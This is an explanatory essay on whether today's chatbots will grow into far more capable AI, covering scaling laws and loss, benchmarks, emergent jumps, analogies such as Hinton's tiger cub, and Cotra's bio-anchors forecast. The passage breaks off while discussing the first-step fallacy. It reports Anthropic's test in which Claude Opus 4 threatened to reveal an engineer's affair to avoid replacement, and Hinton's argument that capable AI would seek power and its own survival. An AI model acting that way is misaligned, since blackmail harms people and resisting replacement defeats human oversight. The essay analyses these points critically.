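# Are today's chatbots an early form of far more capable AI, and can jumps in ability be predicted from scale?

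## What are today's chatbots, and what is being asked about their successors?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a neural network that its developer has trained to predict the next piece of text. The models behind such products have improved a great deal since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many people now describe them as young, comparing them, for instance, to a tiger cub that looks harmless only because it has not grown. Such comparisons are forecasts, and judging them requires knowing how developers build these systems and what they change in the next one.

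### How developers make a chatbot

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives each a number. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "she put the kettle", a good model gives "on" a high probability and "under" a low one. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

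Pretraining is the first, general stage of setting a model's numerical parameters. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The parameters start at random values. At each point in a real text, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute probabilities for the next one. The training program measures how improbable the model made the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the real text more probable. Developers repeat this over a very large collection of text.

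The measure of error for one token is its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over all T tokens:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits per token. A lower loss is better. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way.

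Developers also report the loss as "log-perplexity", usually using natural logarithms instead of base 2. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that all developers should adopt the measure. On text from OpenAI's internal code that the company had kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 as someone choosing among 2.5. The numerical difference is small, but OpenAI says, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 could also make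 productive use of intermediate steps that it wrote out on the way to an answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Druva, a data-security company, states in a blog post that GPT-3 saw about 300 billion tokens, which gives

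6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

According to the same post, Meta's small model Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens for each of its 8 billion parameters. The same rule gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the compute of GPT-3 for a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. "A bigger model" is therefore ambiguous, and a claim about the effects of scale has to specify whether it means parameters, data or compute. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to these quantities, treat them separately for that reason.

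After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings may come from a second model that predicts human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check of whether the final answer is right.

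In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such models to write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation on each question. Developers also wrap models in software, often called a harness, that carries out commands in the model's output, such as searching the web, running code or editing a file. The harness feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. An agent is a system that works through a task this way with little or no human input between steps.

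How much each stage contributes is unsettled, but OpenAI has published figures that bear on the question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The comparison may be distorted because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. But if thezvi's reading is even roughly right, someone who tracked only the pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

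### The strongest systems of late 2026

Three American companies replaced their leading models within nine days of each other in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that, before GPT-6.2 came out, Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with a score of 65. Such rankings soon go out of date because new models come out so often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in a Hindi newspaper, counts twelve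 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point.

The name "chatbot" no longer describes these systems well. For one demonstration, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting an existing proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes a preview feature that sets a team of agents to work from a single prompt. ChatGPT now includes always-on assistants that can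 operate several of a user's own computers, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

The two Anthropic results are demonstrations chosen by the company selling the product, and they come without a count of failed attempts. The eight days is the elapsed time for a thousand agents working together, so it doesn't measure how long a task one agent can finish unaided. Even with generous allowance for these limits, the work goes well beyond answering questions in a chat window.

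### Scores and abilities

Most claims about how good a model is rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right under set limits on tools, time and attempts. TecAdmin gives some figures from Anthropic's own table. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. The order of two models can depend on the test. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9%.

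An ability is what a system can do dependably on tasks of a certain kind, including tasks that aren't in the test. A test score is evidence of that ability, but it can overstate it if the questions leaked into the training data or the test tasks are tidier than real work. It can also understate the ability if the testers phrased the task badly or withheld a tool that the model would have in practice.

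GPT-6.2 Astra had strong benchmark results at launch, but early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, gave confusing responses and declared tasks finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI replied that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that the model was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with an older Claude model. A few reviewers' impressions are weak evidence about a system with a vast number of users, but they do provide some evidence about problems that the benchmarks did not cover.

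An ability can also go unmeasured because nobody has thought to test for it. OpenAI concedes that this may happen with its next models, according to The Free Press Journal.

### Three claims about later systems

People who call present models "early" tend to treat three separate claims as one: that later systems will be much more capable, that those systems will be developed from the present kind, and that someone can predict the size and timing of the gains.

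A person in 1910 might have wondered how travellers would cross the Atlantic fifty years later. The fastest liner then took about four and a half days. By 1960 jet airliners made the trip in hours, but they were not descended from liners. The liners' direct descendants improved much less, and the record-breaker of 1952 took only about a day off the time. A naval architect in 1910 could have predicted that modest improvement, because he could estimate fairly well what a larger hull with stronger engines would do. He could not have predicted the speed of a jet or the date of its first service from any amount of data on ships.

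Each claim has to be made more precise before anyone can test it on language models. "Much more capable" has to refer to some measure or list of tasks. "Descend" has to refer to inheriting methods, data, code and staff experience, because developers commonly start a major new model from fresh random parameters instead of training the old network further. A successor can inherit more or less of these. Kimi K3 replaces three quarters of the usual attention layers, which relate every token to every other, with a different mechanism. Most people would still call it the same kind of system, since its developers pretrained it to predict tokens and then post-trained it. A successor that was not pretrained on text would be harder to classify.

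The third claim covers several kinds of prediction. Someone may be able to predict the next model's loss but not its benchmark scores, or its scores but not the new things people will find it can do. Pachocki asserts part of the claim and denies the rest. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects more "transformative" capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but says the company does not know what they will be. He is confident of the first claim and bases his whole argument on the second. A sceptic could instead believe that the next models will come from the same recipe and that their gains will be easy to calculate but small.

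### Jumps and surprises

People discussing sudden progress also often conflate the shape of a change with whether anyone foresaw it. A gain is smooth if the score climbs in small steps as scale or time increases, and it is a jump if most of the climb falls within a short stretch. Once the axis and scoring rule are chosen, the curve alone determines its shape. Whether the gain was a surprise also depends on what someone had forecast from the evidence available to them.

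A sharp change can be entirely predictable. A model without web access will fail nearly every question about yesterday's news. Its score will jump on the day its developer connects a search tool, and everyone involved can know that date in advance.

OpenAI's loss curve is the reverse case, a change that required no leap from one model to the next but that extending the earlier trend would not have predicted. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fits two straight lines to the company's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take four and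 a half years, but at the new rate it takes under eight months. Insiders may have been less surprised. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, which its own planners knew about and outsiders did not. Calling a change "unpredicted" therefore requires specifying who did not predict it and what information they had, and it is a weaker claim than calling the change "unpredictable".

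How steady progress looks also depends on the time span. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over a few months, the rise is less even. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o1 scored 142.7 that December, so the score rose in three months by about as much as the trend line rises in five. An average over many tests can also climb steadily while individual tests go from near zero to near full marks at different times.

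The hardest cases to classify are those that look both sharp and unforeseen. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and solutions began to arrive after it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The Free Press Journal reports Pachocki's remark that nobody could obviously have told in advance that such abilities would appear at such levels. This is evidence that the jump was unforeseen, at least on the company's word. It is much weaker evidence that the jump was sharp, because an open problem counts only when the whole solution is there, so a steady improvement in mathematical skill would also produce a long period without solutions and then several close together. Scores from the models in between, on problems of graded difficulty, could show whether the improvement was sudden or steady.

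Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and it could not be seen coming from the smaller models' scores. These claims about how the ability changes with scale and whether it was predictable need separate evidence. The first requires testing enough models of intermediate size, and the second requires a prediction that someone wrote down beforehand and that turned out to be wrong.

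## What do comparisons with cubs, children and animal brains claim?

People who call present models young rarely make predictions that could be proved wrong. More often they offer a comparison and let listeners infer a forecast from what they know about tigers or schoolchildren. Each comparison depends on different assumptions about what a language model is and why its successors would be better. Unlike the others, the comparison with the computing power of animal brains produced a forecast with a date.

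### The child machine and the tiger cub

The oldest of these comparisons comes from a plan for building a computer that could pass for a person in a written conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the program by hand. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program would be easy to write. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this search to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness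 can probably think of a change to correct it.

Much as in Turing's plan, developers today start with random parameters, rely on training to produce most of a system's abilities, and try one design after another. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the pupil, yet could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He greatly underestimated the amount of training, which he assumed would be about what a human child needs. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were equivalent to about 100 human lifetimes of experience at normal reading speed.

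Turing acknowledged how little an analogy proves. In the same paper, he compared a mind to an atomic pile, where a disturbance dies away unless the pile is above a critical size, in which case it keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical", so that one idea put into it would lead to many more. He then wrote that this passage and the one after it were not convincing arguments but "recitations tending to produce belief".

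The tiger cub comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports a 2025 television interview in which Hinton said that people are like the owner of a very cute cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. He called the image the best way to understand the situation "emotionally". He put the chance that AI takes control from people at 10 to 20%, and called the number a "wild guess".

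In July 2025 he added, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you." Two months earlier Anthropic had reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

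### The cub as an argument

Hinton's comparison can be written as five premises and a conclusion. The first three premises are about capability, and the other two are about disposition, meaning what the grown system will tend to do.

1. People can still control present AI systems.
2. Later systems will be much more capable.
3. Some of them will be capable enough to take control from people if they act to do so.
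4. A capable system that pursues goals will tend to seek power and its own survival, because both help with almost any goal.
5. Nobody can yet be very sure of training later systems so that this tendency does no harm.
6. So there is a serious chance that later systems will take control from people, and people should worry now.

The claim that AI will become very powerful and the claim that it will act against people need separate reasons, because either could be true without the other. An ox is much stronger than its owner but rarely sets out to hurt him. A house cat hunts all its life but is too small to be a danger to people.

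Hinton's interviewer raised an objection to each half, both from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. On capability, LeCun holds that systems trained mostly on text have no model of the world and cannot plan, so they cannot become very powerful. Hinton answered that they are improving in all these respects. On disposition, LeCun holds that a dangerous system is unlikely unless someone designs bad intentions into it. Hinton replied that an agent needs to be able to set subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport, and that gaining more power is a useful subgoal for nearly every purpose. He says the same of self-preservation, since a system cannot finish its task if someone has switched it off.

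This reply does not depend on the comparison with a tiger, which is dangerous because it inherits a predator's instincts. Hinton said explicitly that a language model would work out the need to survive rather than have it as an instinct. The tiger comparison therefore doesn't support the subgoal argument, whose weak point is the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek it". People often pass up useful power because they have other aims or accept rules, and developers use post-training to produce similar restraint. The blackmail test is some evidence that post-training had not done this reliably in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later systems, whose developers will have trained them differently.

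Hinton concludes that the owner should worry unless he can be "very sure", so a modest probability is enough to justify worry. A critic who wants to remove the worry has to show that one half of the argument is very unlikely, not just that neither half has been proved.

### What a cub has that a language model lacks

The image is persuasive because of what people already know about animals. How much of that knowledge applies to machines depends on four questions, and the answers differ from one comparison to the next.

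| | Does one individual grow? | Have people watched earlier cases? | Has anyone seen the mature form? | What drives the growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cub | Yes | Yes, many | Yes | Genes and food |
| Turing's child machine | Yes, while it learns; the experimenter may then build another | Children yes, machines no | Yes, the adult human mind | Teaching, and the experimenter's changes |
| School grades | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the expert | Maturation and schooling |
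| Animal brains | No, a row of separate species | One history, known from fossils and living species | Yes, the human brain | Natural selection |
| Language models | Mostly no, a series of newly trained networks | Only the generations so far | No | Money, chips, data and research |

A model does grow up during a single training run, as one set of parameters goes from producing noise to producing fluent text. That growth is largely over when the developer releases the model. Developers usually train the next major model from scratch, so it doesn't directly inherit its predecessor's habits. Good or bad behaviour in today's model therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next.

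Copies of a neural network can pool what they learn in a way that cubs and other animals cannot. Developers can train each copy on different material, then combine what the copies have learned by sharing the adjustments to their parameters. Digital Watch reports that Hinton considers this a crucial advantage over people, who can pass on knowledge only slowly.

For the forecast, the most important difference is that nobody has seen a language model's mature form. A tiger's owner knows that he has a cub only because people have seen adult tigers. Someone who had never seen a grown cat of any kind could not tell a tiger cub from an adult of a small species. Calling a language model a cub assumes that most of its growth is still to come, which is what the comparison is supposed to show. Growth so far doesn't settle the matter, since young house cats grow quickly too. Critics call the leap from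 early success to eventual success the first-step fallacy.

Unlike a cub's growth, the improvement of AI models also depends on economic and political decisions, and it continues only as long as someone pays for it. In 2026 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that if investors lost interest, Google or another rich company would buy the data centres of its failed rivals and carry on, with a delay of perhaps a year or two. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the amount of computing power added each year would stop rising. Alexander said that he had not thought much about the question.

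### School grades and uneven abilities

Comparisons with schoolchildren also place successive models on a scale of ability. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely by 2027. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-3 was like a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

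One of the two scales puts GPT-3 in primary school and GPT-4 in high school, while the other puts them in high school and college. Neither man was reporting a measurement, and a scale on which two well-informed people differ by several school years can't support a precise forecast.

Aschenbrenner's argument for his forecast does not depend on the ladder of school grades. Astral Codex Ten summarizes it and refers readers to *Situational Awareness* for a fuller version. The argument is that models have become more capable as developers have increased effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Developers are on course to multiply effective compute by 1,000 to 10,000 by the end of the decade, so models should improve by about as much as they did over the previous three years, which would make them smarter than people. The school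 grades make that improvement easier to picture, but they assume that equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of school years, which nobody has shown.

A child's school grade is informative because children's abilities tend to develop together. A teacher who hears that a pupil is good at calculus can safely assume that the pupil can also read a clock and count change. Language models learn in a different order. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. That September Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test of reading pictures of analogue clocks, some with unusual faces. People got about 89% right, while the best of the eleven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 13%.

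The Olympiad system was not identical to the model that read the clocks, and later models read them much better. But no child wins an Olympiad gold medal before learning to tell the time. The same unevenness appeared in 2026 with harder tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI alongside the finding that AI "still struggles to run a business". Many people who could never do research mathematics manage to run one.

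Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven and expected developers to remove many of the gaps by giving models better tools and more time to work. He may be right about any particular gap, but a grade such as "high-schooler" or "doctorate" doesn't show where the gaps are, so it can't be used to forecast which jobs the next model will be able to do. Alexander suggests task length as a better measure, because models do better against people on short tasks than on long ones.

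### Libraries and ghosts

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare AI models with growing creatures at all. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that a large model is mainly a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also collect what many people know and pass it on in a condensed form.

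On this view, it makes little sense to ask what a model will want when it grows up, because a model is like a library, whose contents and catalogue can improve without it growing up. The view also explains much of the unevenness in what models can do. A model will do well on subjects people have written a great deal about, and badly where knowledge depends on physical skill or trained perception and is seldom written down. Young children, whom Gopnik studies, learn much of what they know by trying things out and seeing what happens, while pretraining gives a model only text that others have written.

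Two developments make this account harder to defend. Reinforcement learning can reward answers that nobody has written before, and OpenAI's models have solved open mathematical problems. Agents also act and see the results, over days in some demonstrations, so they resemble an experimenting child more closely than the chatbots of 2022 did. The four authors could answer that markets also produce results that no participant had in mind. Print and bureaucracy changed societies profoundly, and sometimes for the worse, without wanting anything, so comparing large models to them does not imply that the models are harmless or unimportant. The comparison contradicts much of the half of the cub argument that concerns disposition, but it leaves open how powerful the technology may become.

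Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, takes a position between the two. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built the skill into it. A language model gets its skills by imitating what people have put on the internet, which makes it a kind of spirit of the people who wrote the text. Karpathy still accepts that the result is a kind of mind, but one with a different origin that developed under different pressures. If he is right, we can learn little about the next model from how animals mature, though language models can still become more capable.

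### From animal brains to a required amount of compute

Comparisons with brains use numbers, so people can check them. In his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. Those programs needed about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and graphics cards for home computers roughly did so early in the decade. But a graphics card does nothing intelligent until someone writes a program for it or trains a network to run on it, and Moravec's estimate leaves out the computation needed for that training.

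Cotra tried to include it in her report, posted as a draft in September 2020. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Epoch AI explains that many copies of such a model, running together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the brain, which she took to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, so she allowed the model ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in a second.

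The next step was to work out how much training a model of that size would need. From the ratios in existing networks, Cotra inferred about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. Her formula for the training compute is

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of parameters P. She estimated K and the exponent α from machine-learning theory and experiments. The effective horizon is the length of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word it can be about a second. For learning to manage a company it might be years.

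If the model needs about one example per parameter and each example lasts 30 seconds, training takes roughly 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP, some 300 million times as much as GPT-3. Making each example a thousand times as long would increase the total a thousandfold. Cotra called this length, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty and split this approach into three versions.

Cotra added three other ways to read the comparison with biology. The "lifetime" anchor counts the activity of one brain from birth to the age of 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because networks need much more experience than people do. The "evolution" anchor counts the activity of all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, over 10¹⁶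 seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The "genome" anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, trained over long horizons. The table gives her weights for the anchors and Epoch AI's summary of their typical requirements.

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
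| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The requirements run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a factor of ten trillion, so "the compute of a brain" is a very imprecise quantity. Cotra's framework also implies that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She found this not obviously inconsistent with what people could see. The check is weak, because nobody has a fair test for comparing a language model with a bee.

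The allowance for inefficient human designs also has a weakness. Cotra estimated the gap between human and natural designs partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on an observation by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

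### From compute to a year, and what went wrong

Cotra converted compute requirements into dates by estimating how quickly developers could meet them. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Combining these assumptions with the weighted anchors gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

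By 2026 most people in the field expected such systems sooner, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) asked where the calculation had failed. Alexander relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared the inputs with figures Epoch AI collected between 2020 and 2025. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of compute, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Her large mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch's figure was about 200%. She had also left out developers' tendency to train for longer, which was a smaller error.

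Compounding makes that difference enormous. After ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by about 59,000. Taking all the inputs together, Alexander reports that the forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year when the real rate was 10.7-fold. The effect on the date follows from a simple formula:

years = log(required compute ÷ available compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

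Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, or 10¹¹ times as much. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in about 20 years, around 2040, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in under 11 years, around 2031. Cotra's own date is later than these estimates because her full model allows for growth to slow and gives weight to much higher anchors. When Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, the result was 2030.

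The faulty input rested on little evidence, and Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months up to 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, reasoning that researchers can improve efficiency more easily on a narrow, well-defined task than on a broad one. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found instead that efficiency rises faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain to be discovered.

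One reader suspected that Cotra had started with a respectable-sounding date and would have adjusted some other number to reach it if this one had been right. He was suggesting ordinary wishful reasoning, not deceit. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that she had little room to adjust this input because there was hardly any research on the subject, and that even a more generous reading of Hernandez and Brown would have left the date much too late. The reader pointed out that Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040 in 2022 through several other changes to the model, so she had room to adjust other parts of it.

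Critics had noticed parts of the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also described the forecast for algorithms as shaky. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now treat as the middle of the range.

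Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, rejected the method because he did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten says this prediction has not come true yet, because it considers reasoning models too small a change to qualify. That is open to dispute, since if thezvi is right about how much of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning, a model that counts training compute missed an important source of improvement, even if the newer methods still rest on pretrained networks. Yudkowsky also argued that the date would be earlier than 2050 whether present methods succeeded or researchers found better ones, and the date is now expected to be earlier than that.

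The retrospective supports the comparison with brains less than it may seem to. All the corrected inputs describe the computer industry. They change how fast developers cover the distance to transformative AI, but the estimate of that distance still comes from biology, and no transformative system exists yet to check it against. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters believe in 2026, but events have not yet confirmed it.

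We can now begin to test the anchors against evidence. If effective compute did grow 10.7-fold a year after GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards, about fifty times the lifetime anchor's typical requirement. AI has not yet caused a second Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% weight and a long tail of higher values, so this slightly supports her judgement. The same growth would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor around 2031, when the comparison will be easier to judge.

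The evidence is harder to interpret for Cotra's horizon, the length of experience needed to train a model. Astral Codex Ten treats a horizon of seconds as ruled out because METR finds that models can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of task that a model can do once it is trained. If short examples were enough for training, one would expect a model that learns mostly by predicting the next token to be able to work for hours, as current models can. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also contributed to that ability, so the success of current models does not settle which horizon is right.

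Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended a more modest use of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he uses it to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Training one huge network by brute force is expensive, so a cheaper route would bring the date forward. Read this way, the report gave a reason in 2020 not to assume that transformative AI was centuries away. The error over algorithms does little to weaken that claim, though it matters more for anyone who planned around 2050.

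## Does early success show that the road leads further?

The comparisons with cubs and schoolchildren depend on the assumption that present systems can develop into far more capable ones. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called taking this kind of progress for granted the "first-step fallacy", a mistake he had watched people make in his own field, machine translation.

### From the toy box to the moon

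Bar-Hillel believed he was the only person working full-time on machine translation in June 1952. By 1958 about 250 people were, according to Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, and early programs had persuaded many of them that good automatic translation was close. Those programs looked up words in a dictionary and applied grammar rules, which was enough for simple sentences.

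In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) replied with a short story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. It includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Asia Times (2020) explains that readers take the pen to be a playpen because they know a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar do not contain that knowledge, and Bar-Hillel did not believe anyone could give a machine everything people know about the world. He thought the quick early gains had come from the easy problems, and that the few remaining problems were very hard.

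He later extended the point to AI in general, telling an audience of AI researchers that getting a computer to do something badly for the first time is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this too generous, because it assumes that the first step went in the right direction. He described the fallacy as the belief that AI research has always been moving along a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this definition and Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

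Bar-Hillel warned that researchers could underestimate how much work remained, and Dreyfus warned that they could be using the wrong approach. A forecast that only underestimates the remaining work still comes true, but late. If the approach is wrong, more of the same work won't help, and researchers have to start again with a different one.

### What the fallacy rules out

The faulty inference has two lines:

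1. A method has produced early results on the way to a goal.
2. So more work with the same method will reach the goal.

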